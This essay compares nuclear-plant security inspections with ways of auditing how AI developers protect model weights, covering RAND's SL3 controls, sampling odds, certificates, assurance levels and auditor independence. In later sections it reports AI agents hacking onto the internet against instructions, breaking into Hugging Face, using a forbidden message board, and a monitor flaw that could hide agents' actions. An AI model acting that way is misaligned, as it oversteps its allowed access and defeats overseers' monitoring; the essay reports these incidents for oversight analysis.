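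The staff proposed to stop calling mock attack exercises effective or ineffective and to stop treating a lost exercise as a finding in itself. Plants could write the detailed scenario, subject to NRC approval, using target sets, routes and attack features that the NRC selected. The staff also planned to evaluate an industry-developed scoring method that would limit how many features of the design basis threat the attackers could combine. The NRC would no longer stage certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unattended openings.

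The staff's reasons were that simulations and pauses can skew an exercise, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. A plant that expects a grade has an incentive to argue for an easier test, but it might try out its weak spots if it expected only advice. The staff also listed drawbacks: inspectors might miss violations in lower-risk areas and discover cybersecurity faults later, and the public might doubt that the tests were independent.

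On 2 April, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved most of the package but kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection instead of the two that the staff wanted, along with an inspection of one exercise run by the plant. They also went further than the staff had proposed by deciding that, after the current cycle, the NRC would only observe a plant's own exercise. The staff must present a plan for this change by June 2028, and the agency is to adjust its oversight promptly if it sees "significant declines or adverse trends". The NEI had asked in July 2025 for an end to NRC-led exercises, an option that Lyman says the staff had not offered the commissioners.

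The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman comparing the future exercises to professional wrestling and arguing that they break the law. Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to "conduct" the security evaluations. But it requires the agency to reduce conflicts of interest only as the agency "determines to be necessary and appropriate", which leaves the commissioners considerable room. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's paper, but the paper did not include the move to observation alone, so their view doesn't settle whether that move is legal.

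*Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN report on the wider cuts in reactor inspections, quoted former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, who pointed to the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. Lyman also objects to a proposed rule under which a deliberate meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not count as radiological sabotage, because the projected radiation doses to the public would be within permitted limits.

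The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told reporters in March that the plants were among the country's "most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities" (Camacho 2026, *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*). The NRC told Gardner that concerns about conflicts of interest are "significantly reduced" now that the exercises are for training and are no longer graded pass or fail.

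That reply has some logic, since a plant gains less by rigging a test that nobody grades. But ending the grades creates a worse problem, because the commissioners promised to restore oversight if performance declines, and the record of wins and losses was the clearest way to notice a decline. The staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would have to change because there would be no formal outcomes to include. The public will lose the only regular figure on how often the guards lost.

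### Rules made without the public

The staff gathered opinions for SECY-26-0015 partly through what they called "closed public meetings", and also held open meetings in August 2025 and January 2026. Critics were complaining long before these meetings that industry helps write rules nobody else can read.

After September 2001 the NRC tightened security by sending orders directly to its licensees, including the April 2003 order that raised the design basis threat. Orders take effect quickly, which is useful in an emergency. But the NRC kept the details secret as Safeguards Information and did not invite the public comment that American agencies normally seek before making a general rule. Public Citizen objected that the NRC was making a general rule in secret.

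The companies could read the orders and argue about them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported in 2006 that NRC staff had consulted the industry on draft changes to the threat, and that this created the appearance that the industry had influenced the outcome. Some consultation makes sense, because plant managers know what their guards can do. But private talks between a regulator and the firms it regulates should include someone to argue the other side, and people who wanted stricter rules did not take part.

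The NRC eventually invited public comment on the general text of the rule, which it completed in 2007, while keeping the numbers secret. The public could therefore have debated the principles without seeing the numbers, though the agency may not have had time for a debate in 2003. Many of the objections were about aircraft, because the rule did not require plants to be able to defeat an attack from the air.

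Public Citizen challenged the rule, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Congress had told the agency to consider attacks from the air, and the judges found that it had done so and had given adequate reasons for leaving them out of the rule. The court did not decide whether the plants were safe. Opponents could challenge the omission of aircraft only because Congress had named that danger in a public law. They could not have brought a similar case about the number of attackers on the ground, because they didn't know that number.

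### The Sellafield prosecution

A British prosecution made a cybersecurity failure public without exposing the technical details. Sellafield, in north-west England, is the country's largest nuclear site and stores much of its radioactive waste. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates security there, prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the site. In June 2024 the company pleaded guilty to three offences between 2019 and 2023, and that October a court fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs.

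The public learned that Sellafield Ltd had not followed its own approved security plan. It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network, and it had not arranged the yearly system checks the plan required. The ONR publicly named the company, the period and the kind of failure, but left out technical details that would help an intruder. The NRC reveals less about a significant finding at an American plant.

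The ONR said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, though a company with poor security may also be poor at detecting intruders. The fine was small for an organisation that spends more than £2 billion a year, mostly public money, so the publicity was probably the heavier penalty. But the failures had lasted about four years. Outsiders could also read about Sellafield's cybersecurity failings in the Guardian in December 2023, before the ONR announced the prosecution in March 2024.

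### Who caught what

Congress's auditors gave the earliest warning. In 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that nuclear plants could not repel well-armed intruders who knew the site. Their warning came 14 years before the NRC began leading mock attacks. Auditors can read secret material and publish their conclusions, but they can't make anyone act on them.

The 1998 leak got a faster response than any audit, but it depended on a few employees who were willing to defy their managers. The next dissenters may be less brave, or less careful about what they reveal. The inspector general's audit is more dependable because it doesn't require courage, though the inspector general chose to examine the quality of the inspections and not the strength of the plants. The courts did least to uncover weaknesses, because the Ninth Circuit reviewed the NRC's reasons and the British court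 dealt with faults that the regulator had already found.

None of these checks could show whether a particular plant would defeat a real attack today. The absence of a terrorist attack on an American plant doesn't show this either. Lyman recalls the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because the plotters wrongly believed that the airspace around it was protected. Their mistake may have protected the plant, which is a point in favour of secrecy, but it had nothing to do with the quality of the NRC's inspections.

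## What would an inspector of an AI developer have to check?

An NRC inspector arrives at a nuclear plant with a rule, an agency-approved security plan and a list of the equipment the guards must protect. Someone inspecting an AI developer would have to work out which standard applies, where the company keeps its weights, whether the protections around them work, and how long those findings will stay valid. Choosing a standard became easier in August 2026, when RAND published a detailed one for SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

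### A standard that anyone can read

RAND's framework consists of 262 controls, which are individual security measures such as encrypting a file or closing the accounts of people who leave. RAND's researchers adapted the list from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote mainly for the federal government's computer systems. Many security auditors already know the catalogue, so most of the checking should not need rare expertise in AI. The researchers intended companies to adopt the controls in stages, over six to 12 months. RAND is not a regulator, so its framework is not binding.

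The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, close to the number its earlier work implied. In 2024, RAND's experts judged that eight of their 38 routes were probably out of reach for every attacker up to the SL3 class but within reach of states. That leaves at most 30 routes for criminals and insiders.

SL3 doesn't cover foreign intelligence agencies, which is a large exclusion because Khanna, Banks and Grassley were all writing about China. Even if a company proved that it met all 262 controls, the three would not know whether Chinese intelligence could take the weights. Two other documents do deal with states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building for running finished models, with hardware that lets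 data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such centres today with proven technology. But staff would have to work with few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on entry, so RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not expect them to suit most uses.

RAND's attacker classes differ from the NRC's design basis threat mainly in what the public may read. The NRC keeps the details of its assumed attackers secret. RAND publishes both the attacker classes and the security measures, and only a company's way of carrying out those measures needs to stay secret. A customer who hears that a company has the measures in place can look up what they involve.

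Thieves can look for what the list leaves out, but most of the omissions are attacks that RAND thinks are beyond criminals' abilities, and a state capable of them would learn little from the list.

The NRC also gives plants a goal and then stages an attack to see whether they reach it, whereas RAND's framework is a list of measures. A company could adopt them all and still be breached by a clever gang. Criminals also attack technology companies all the time, while a nuclear plant may never face a real assault. RAND's 2024 feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warned that the chance of at least one success is higher if many groups try. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent.

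### What the companies have promised

Most frontier developers made promises about weight security before RAND's SL3 framework existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Every policy except that of the South Korean company Naver covered weight security. Companies usually promise to protect the weights against more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous.

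Some of the wording in AI developers' policies gives an inspector little to check. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability must have "appropriate security controls" during development. Amazon promises that its developers will "apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold. If an inspector called a company's controls inappropriate and the company disagreed, the wording wouldn't settle the argument. xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so the company could hardly violate them.

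An inspector can test a promise more easily if it names a standard and a trigger. If a company promised to reach SL3 before any of its models crossed a certain threshold, an inspector could compare the date it recorded the test result showing a model had crossed the threshold with the date the last required control took effect. Eight of the 12 policies include conditions for halting development, and the same two dates would show whether the company kept training when it should have stopped.

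An inspector would also have to check how the developer decides whether a model has reached the threshold for stronger security, because the developer runs the tests and judges the results itself. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, notes that no outsider wrote or applied the rules OpenAI used to classify its GPT-6 Astra model, and that the same is true of other classifications of this kind. A company that wanted to postpone expensive security measures could delay the tests or run them half-heartedly.

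California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so they now have a legal reason to keep the wording vague. All 12 companies also provide for updates to their policies, so an inspector would have to establish which version was in force on the day in question.

### Finding the copies

The inspector has to find every copy of the weights before testing how well they are protected. Inspectors at a nuclear fuel factory can check for theft by comparing the records with the uranium itself, but this doesn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND's 2024 list of attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, which a developer might have in a backup, on a test server or on rented cloud machines.

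The inspector could ask for the company's inventory of model weights and then search for unlisted copies. Searching for very large files would be a sensible start, but it would miss some copies. Developers often compress weights to make a model cheaper to run, and a thief might be content with the compressed version. An incomplete inventory undermines the rest of the inspection, since the company may apply all 262 controls perfectly to the listed copies and leave others unprotected.

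### One rule and five kinds of evidence

Suppose the inspector wants to check the copying rule described earlier, which limits access to people whose work demands it and requires a second person's approval. A RAND table of controls on model weights lists similar measures: encryption, access for authorised staff only, and limits based on role. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information that auditors can use, from policies and organisation charts to interviews, logs and infrastructure. It concerns the company's own auditors, but an outside inspector would need much the same material.

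Documents show what the company intends. They can be enough to show that it fails the rule, for example if the policy lets a manager approve his own requests. They cannot show on their own that the company follows the rule, because staff may ignore the policy and a company can write one the week before the visit.

The system settings show who can copy the file now. If the policy names 12 people and the storage system gives permission to 19 accounts, the inspector has found seven accounts that the policy doesn't mention, perhaps including one that belongs to a contractor who left last year. The inspector should watch an administrator produce the list instead of accepting a screenshot. Even then, the list shows only who has access at that moment, and someone may have removed the extra accounts that morning. It may also omit administrators who don't have permission to copy the file but could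 give it to themselves in a minute.

Interviews are the best way to learn about workarounds. An engineer can explain what staff do when the approval tool fails at night and a customer needs the model moved. If they all use a shared emergency password, the inspector would not learn that from the policy or the list of accounts. But honest staff may hold back in front of a manager, and a disloyal insider will lie.

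An inspector can use logs to check whether staff had prior approval for each copy they made in the last six months. A computer can check every copy, so there is no need to sample. A copy without prior approval means that someone broke the rule, whether out of haste or to steal. Logs won't show copying on a system that doesn't keep them, and an administrator with enough access could delete entries unless the company stores them out of the administrator's reach. Logs also won't reveal an employee who has taken a bribe, makes an approved copy for a genuine task and then passes it on.

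In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in, much as mock attackers do at a nuclear plant. They might start from an ordinary employee's laptop and try to reach a dummy file that the company guards the same way as the weights. This can uncover combinations of flaws that are not on any checklist, such as a fault in the payroll system that exposes a password which also opens the approval tool. A successful break-in is hard to dispute, but a failed one shows only that the company withstood one team, on the routes it tried, in the weeks it had.

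Testers also can't actually blackmail an employee, so the test is weakest at checking defences against insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to stop. RAND's experts in 2024 largely agreed in their ratings of ordinary hacking but differed widely on bribery, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. An inspector will therefore usually be more confident about a company's defences against hackers than about its defences against its own staff.

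*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and sketches three that could apply to AI developers. Only the one with the force of law includes penetration tests by the government. Under the two voluntary regimes, developers would undergo regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known faults, so it would find a server with out-of-date software but would not detect that a manager can approve his own requests.

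Gomez and colleagues warn that technical evidence gives better assurance but is riskier for the company to share. The risk is manageable for this rule because the inspector never needs to see the weights. The inspector could visit the company's office, read the list of people with access, and leave with only a count and a note of the discrepancies.

### The certificates that developers already hold

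Frontier developers already pay outsiders to examine parts of their security and usually announce the results on web pages called trust centres. Two common schemes are SOC 2, a type of report written by accounting firms, and ISO 27001, an international standard. Companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies may also seek approval under FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking such services.

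| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | What may remain unknown about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | Whether the controls around a described system meet general criteria; a Type II report covers how they worked over a period of months | Whether the described system includes the computers that hold unreleased models |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body that a national accreditation body has approved | Whether the company has a sound process for identifying and managing security risks | Whether the measures it chose would stop a capable thief |
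| FedRAMP | An accredited outside assessor | Whether a cloud service meets a set of controls from NIST's catalogue | Whether anyone examined systems outside the service that the government buys |

These schemes have an advantage over a company's own policy. The State of AI points out that outsiders write and apply the rules, and that somebody vouches for the assessors. FedRAMP may be especially useful because RAND's SL3 controls come from the same NIST catalogue, so an inspector could reuse some of the results.

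But none of the three schemes requires a company to show that it could defeat a particular class of attacker. FedRAMP sets stricter requirements where a breach would do more harm. That is sensible for government records, but it doesn't establish whether a criminal syndicate could copy a model.

An inspector would first have to check what any security certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, directs auditors in its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* to obtain any existing SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 reports and check that they cover the environments where the company trains its models. A developer could have a clean report on its chat service while keeping its most valuable model on a research cluster that the auditors never examined. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that outside checks cover whether developers comply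 with their own safety frameworks.

### Thirty controls out of 262

Testing every control with every kind of evidence would take a long time, so an inspector might choose some at random. Suppose that the inspector tests 30 of the 262 and that any test of a failing control reveals the failure. If *k* controls are failing, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − C(262 − *k*, 30) / C(262, 30)

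Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that the sample misses every failing control. This is easier to work out one failing control at a time. The sample leaves out 232 of the 262 controls, so the chance of missing the first failing control is 232/262. If the sample misses the first, the chance of missing the second is 231/261, and so on. Multiplying *k* of these fractions together gives the chance of finding no failing controls.

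| Failing controls | Share of the 262 | Chance that the inspector finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 31% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 46% |
| 13 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 26 | 9.9% | 96% |

Testing a sample of 30 controls is therefore quite likely to reveal a company that neglects security in general, but unlikely to reveal a single gap in a company that is otherwise careful. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single failing control, the inspector would have to test 249 of the 262. Even if 24 controls were failing, about one in eleven, an inspector testing 30 would find nothing wrong in roughly one inspection in twenty.

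Checking a sample of 15 controls instead of 30 lowers the chance of catching a company with 13 failures from 80 per cent to 54 per cent. That is a reason to watch decisions like the NRC's 2025 instruction that inspectors should normally examine only the minimum number of samples.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that tests catch every fault and that the company doesn't know the sample in advance. Real tests sometimes miss faults. If a test catches only seven failures in ten, the chance of finding a lone gap falls from 11 per cent to 8. If the company knows which 30 controls will be tested, it will repair only those.

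A thief looks for the weak point, and RAND warned in 2024 that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from the others. But a gap may not be fatal, because good security has several layers and the next may hold if one fails. Thirteen missed training sessions could easily be less serious than one unguarded copy of the weights.

An inspector could deal with this by testing the most important controls every time and sampling the rest. Suppose that 10 of the 30 tests always go to controls whose failure alone could expose the weights, and the other 20 go to a random choice from the remaining 252. The inspector will then find any failure among the 10. But if 13 controls are failing and none of them is among the 10, the chance of finding one falls from 80 per cent to about 67. I think that is a good trade-off as long as a penetration test accompanies it, because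 the testers will look for a gap the way a thief would.

### How quickly the verdict goes out of date

A nuclear plant keeps the same walls and most of the same vital equipment for decades, and the NRC tests each plant's guards with a mock attack once every three years. AI companies change much faster. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that major new models appear roughly every 110 days. If a single developer kept up that pace, it would release about ten new models in three years, each with its own weights to guard and perhaps new servers and staff with access. It would release one to three models in the six to 12 months that RAND allows for adopting its controls.

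Some findings last longer than others. Gomez and colleagues judged that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get round its safeguards. They thought access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly, and a company's decision-making more slowly still. A finding that the company has a sound approval system might still hold after several new models, while a list of who can copy the weights could be wrong within days.

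Attackers also improve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on weights, expects AI models to give more and more help to attackers with modest resources. Because the definition of SL3 depends on what criminals and insiders can do, a company could fall below it without changing anything. The NRC tells plants when it raises the design basis threat, but AI developers get no such notice when criminals become more capable.

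A new model might also need a higher level of security than the old one. An inspector could then correctly report that a company meets SL3, but that wouldn't be enough if its latest model should have SL4. Reactors don't become more attractive targets every few months in this way.

The high-security data centres that RAND proposes would avoid much of this trouble, because their software would stay fixed and few people could enter. An inspector's findings about one of them might stay valid for almost as long as findings about a reactor. But most developers wouldn't want to do their daily work under those restrictions.

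More frequent inspection would help elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels that runs from audits over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. But frequent checks interrupt developers and security staff and expose secrets to outsiders more often. A less intrusive arrangement would give each verdict an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, such as a move to a new data centre or the training of a model that crosses a capability threshold. After such an event, the inspector could recheck only the controls it affected and leave the rest until the verdict expired.

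## Who could be trusted to look inside?

A good checker of a frontier developer's security would understand how intruders work, have no stake in the verdict, see the real evidence and keep it confidential. No kind of checker does well on all four. The developer knows its own systems best but has the most to lose from a bad verdict. Private auditors had extensive access to some companies in 2026, but mostly to study how AI models behave, and the companies strongly influenced the terms. Government teams know the most about foreign spies, but many of the people who best understand AI companies would struggle to join them.

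| Checker | Expertise | Independence | Access | Ability to keep a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own systems best | None | Complete | No new reader learns anything |
| Private auditors | Good on AI behaviour or on ordinary computer security, seldom on both | Depends on who chooses and pays them | What the developer agrees to | Contracts and reputation |
| Safety institutes | Good on testing models | Don't need the developer's money, but do need its cooperation | Mostly by agreement | Rules for government staff |
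| Cleared government or intelligence teams | Good on state attackers, less so on AI companies | Don't need the developer's money, but have interests of their own | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Vetting, backed by criminal law |

### When companies check themselves

A company's own security staff can examine everything, every day, without revealing secrets to outsiders. Self-attestation also costs regulators very little. But its record in other industries is poor, as Mitch and colleagues found when they studied what happened after American officials started testing self-reported claims.

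The Department of Health and Human Services enforces HIPAA, the law that protects medical records. At first it relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and their contractors to assess themselves, and it rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

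The Department of Defense let its contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. The faults included weak protection of sensitive unclassified information and missing multifactor login, which RAND's scale expects even of a company that defends only against amateurs. These findings helped end the department's reliance on self-certification, and many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win a contract.

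HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, including many small ones with little security expertise, and plenty of defence contractors are small too. A gap at OpenAI or Google is less likely to come from honest ignorance. But frontier developers have the same incentive to overstate their security, because security costs money now and a false claim has no consequences until somebody checks it. Mitch and colleagues also warn that there is too little public data to say which kind of oversight produces the best security. The two cases are good evidence that unchecked claims are often false, but they don't prove that audits keep thieves out.

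Outside checks can also fail. Businesses that handle payment cards undergo automated security scans, but when researchers tested the scanning tools, some missed known vulnerabilities. As a result, some companies had received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

A company that checks itself also decides when to tell anyone what it found. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model until it had better safeguards and later disclosed the incident voluntarily, but apparently at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

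### The four AI Assurance Levels

The scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 measures how much confidence an audit gives, not how good the company's security is. An auditor could have very high confidence that a company's defences are poor. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' loose estimates, and the dates are their guesses at the time.

| Level | What auditors see | Time and cost | When feasible | What they could still miss |
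|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, which they can question but not open up; a few internal documents; some staff | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | More of the systems' inner workings; security documents; records of decisions; staff from across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
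| AAL-3, high | Anything they ask for, over several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, if heavy investment began soon | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, through several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

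Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The minimum is too low for weight security, because an auditor who questions a model can learn whether it will help a hacker but not who can copy its weights. An inspector needs settings, logs and interviews, which become available only from about AAL-2. Even at that level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They would probably catch a careless company but could miss one that was hiding an unlisted copy of the weights.

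Another difficulty is finding people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues reported that ordinary security auditing was mature at the end of 2025, but that outside review of AI-specific risks, including the protection of weights, was "far less developed". They suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists, such as penetration testers, and take responsibility for the whole result. Some of the authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for them.

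To protect the company's secrets, they propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The auditors could use monitored devices that the company issues, and divide the subjects among themselves so that fewer of them see everything. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a small "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and stays out of decisions that the knowledge could distort. An auditor who leaked would face legal and professional penalties.

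This would work well for an access list, but the verdict would rest on the judgment of a few people reading what the company gives them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. The rule is sensible, but an auditor who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to apply it.

### Who pays the auditor?

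A developer that chooses its own auditor can also replace it. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but recognise that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract. Unpaid evaluators face a similar pressure, since they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its future models.

Under one proposal, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Auditors should also disclose their financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees.

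The revenue limit would be hard for specialist auditors to meet. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equal fees would need at least seven clients to keep each within 15 per cent of its revenue, so two such auditors would need 14. METR's survey covered only 12 companies with frontier safety policies, too few for both auditors if each company hired one lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the limit may have to be higher or that auditors could also serve other kinds of client.

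A large firm with many other clients may have a different conflict. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it would easily pass a revenue test. But Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The rule could exclude some of the letter writers' larger competitors, but it is a good one, because a firm can lose a profitable partnership over a harsh report even if its audit fee is small.

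Somebody other than the developer could pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers in regulated sectors, without recommending any of them. Insurers have a strong incentive to measure risks accurately, but only the risks they cover. If a foreign state stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, much of the harm would fall on people outside the developer's policy. Under a levy, an auditor's income wouldn't depend on the client's approval, as long as developers didn't also choose the auditors.

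METR takes no payment from developers for this kind of assessment. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on donors for money and on the companies for access.

### What outsiders have seen

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, not the security of the weights. Most of the access outsiders have gained since then has been for similar purposes.

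After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three outsiders from AI safety non-profits, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without pay from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff answered questions. With this access they found, among other things, that about 1,200 agents had used a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

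Under the agreement, the investigators also did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs or the later compromise of its infrastructure. The compromise would have been the most useful part for understanding weight security, since it concerned the developer's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators stated publicly that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI was the client and published the report.

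METR later listed what independent investigators of such incidents need. The list, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, includes running the models themselves, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Investigators of a suspected weight theft would also want to interview staff, but instead of models, transcripts and training data they would need network logs, access records and the machines the thief had touched.

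A second exercise at OpenAI came closer to a security inspection. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. This is much like the on-site reading that Brundage and colleagues proposed. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

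OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Unlike the NRC, these evaluators could not require repairs.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

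Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

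This is the best access on public record, and its limits would do little harm to a review of weight security, because an inspector can check who may copy a model without knowing its design. Staffing is a bigger problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could probably check the most important controls on weights if they did nothing else, but METR's team has other risks to study.

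OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. None of these assessments covers how OpenAI protects its weights.

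The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and nobody will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Such a rule would badly hurt a weight-security inspection, because inspectors depend on interviews to find workarounds.

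Employees may also be afraid to talk. This autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

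### Safety institutes and intelligence agencies

Safety institutes avoid the problem of the fee because taxpayers fund them. Brundage and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, CAISI, has far less. Both are known for testing models before release, but outsiders can't easily tell whether either has reviewed how a developer guards its weights. Such a review could be confidential, and governments publish little about their assessments, though the British institute publishes more than most.

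People who are good at testing models may lack the skills to search a company's servers for stray copies. An institute could borrow people who have those skills from a national cybersecurity agency, which would give it both kinds of expertise without a commercial interest in the result.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to keep up with the industry, and that one institution shouldn't hold too much power over AI. The record of other regulators partly supports their argument. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of HIPAA investigators fell 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while incidents and complaints rose substantially. When the FedRAMP programme was slow to approve cloud services, some federal agencies used uncertified ones.

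But the argument is weaker for weight security than for AI auditing in general. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and most of the necessary skills exist throughout the security industry. The NRC covers 55 plants with 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors. A government that wanted to inspect a dozen AI companies could probably hire enough people, though it would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

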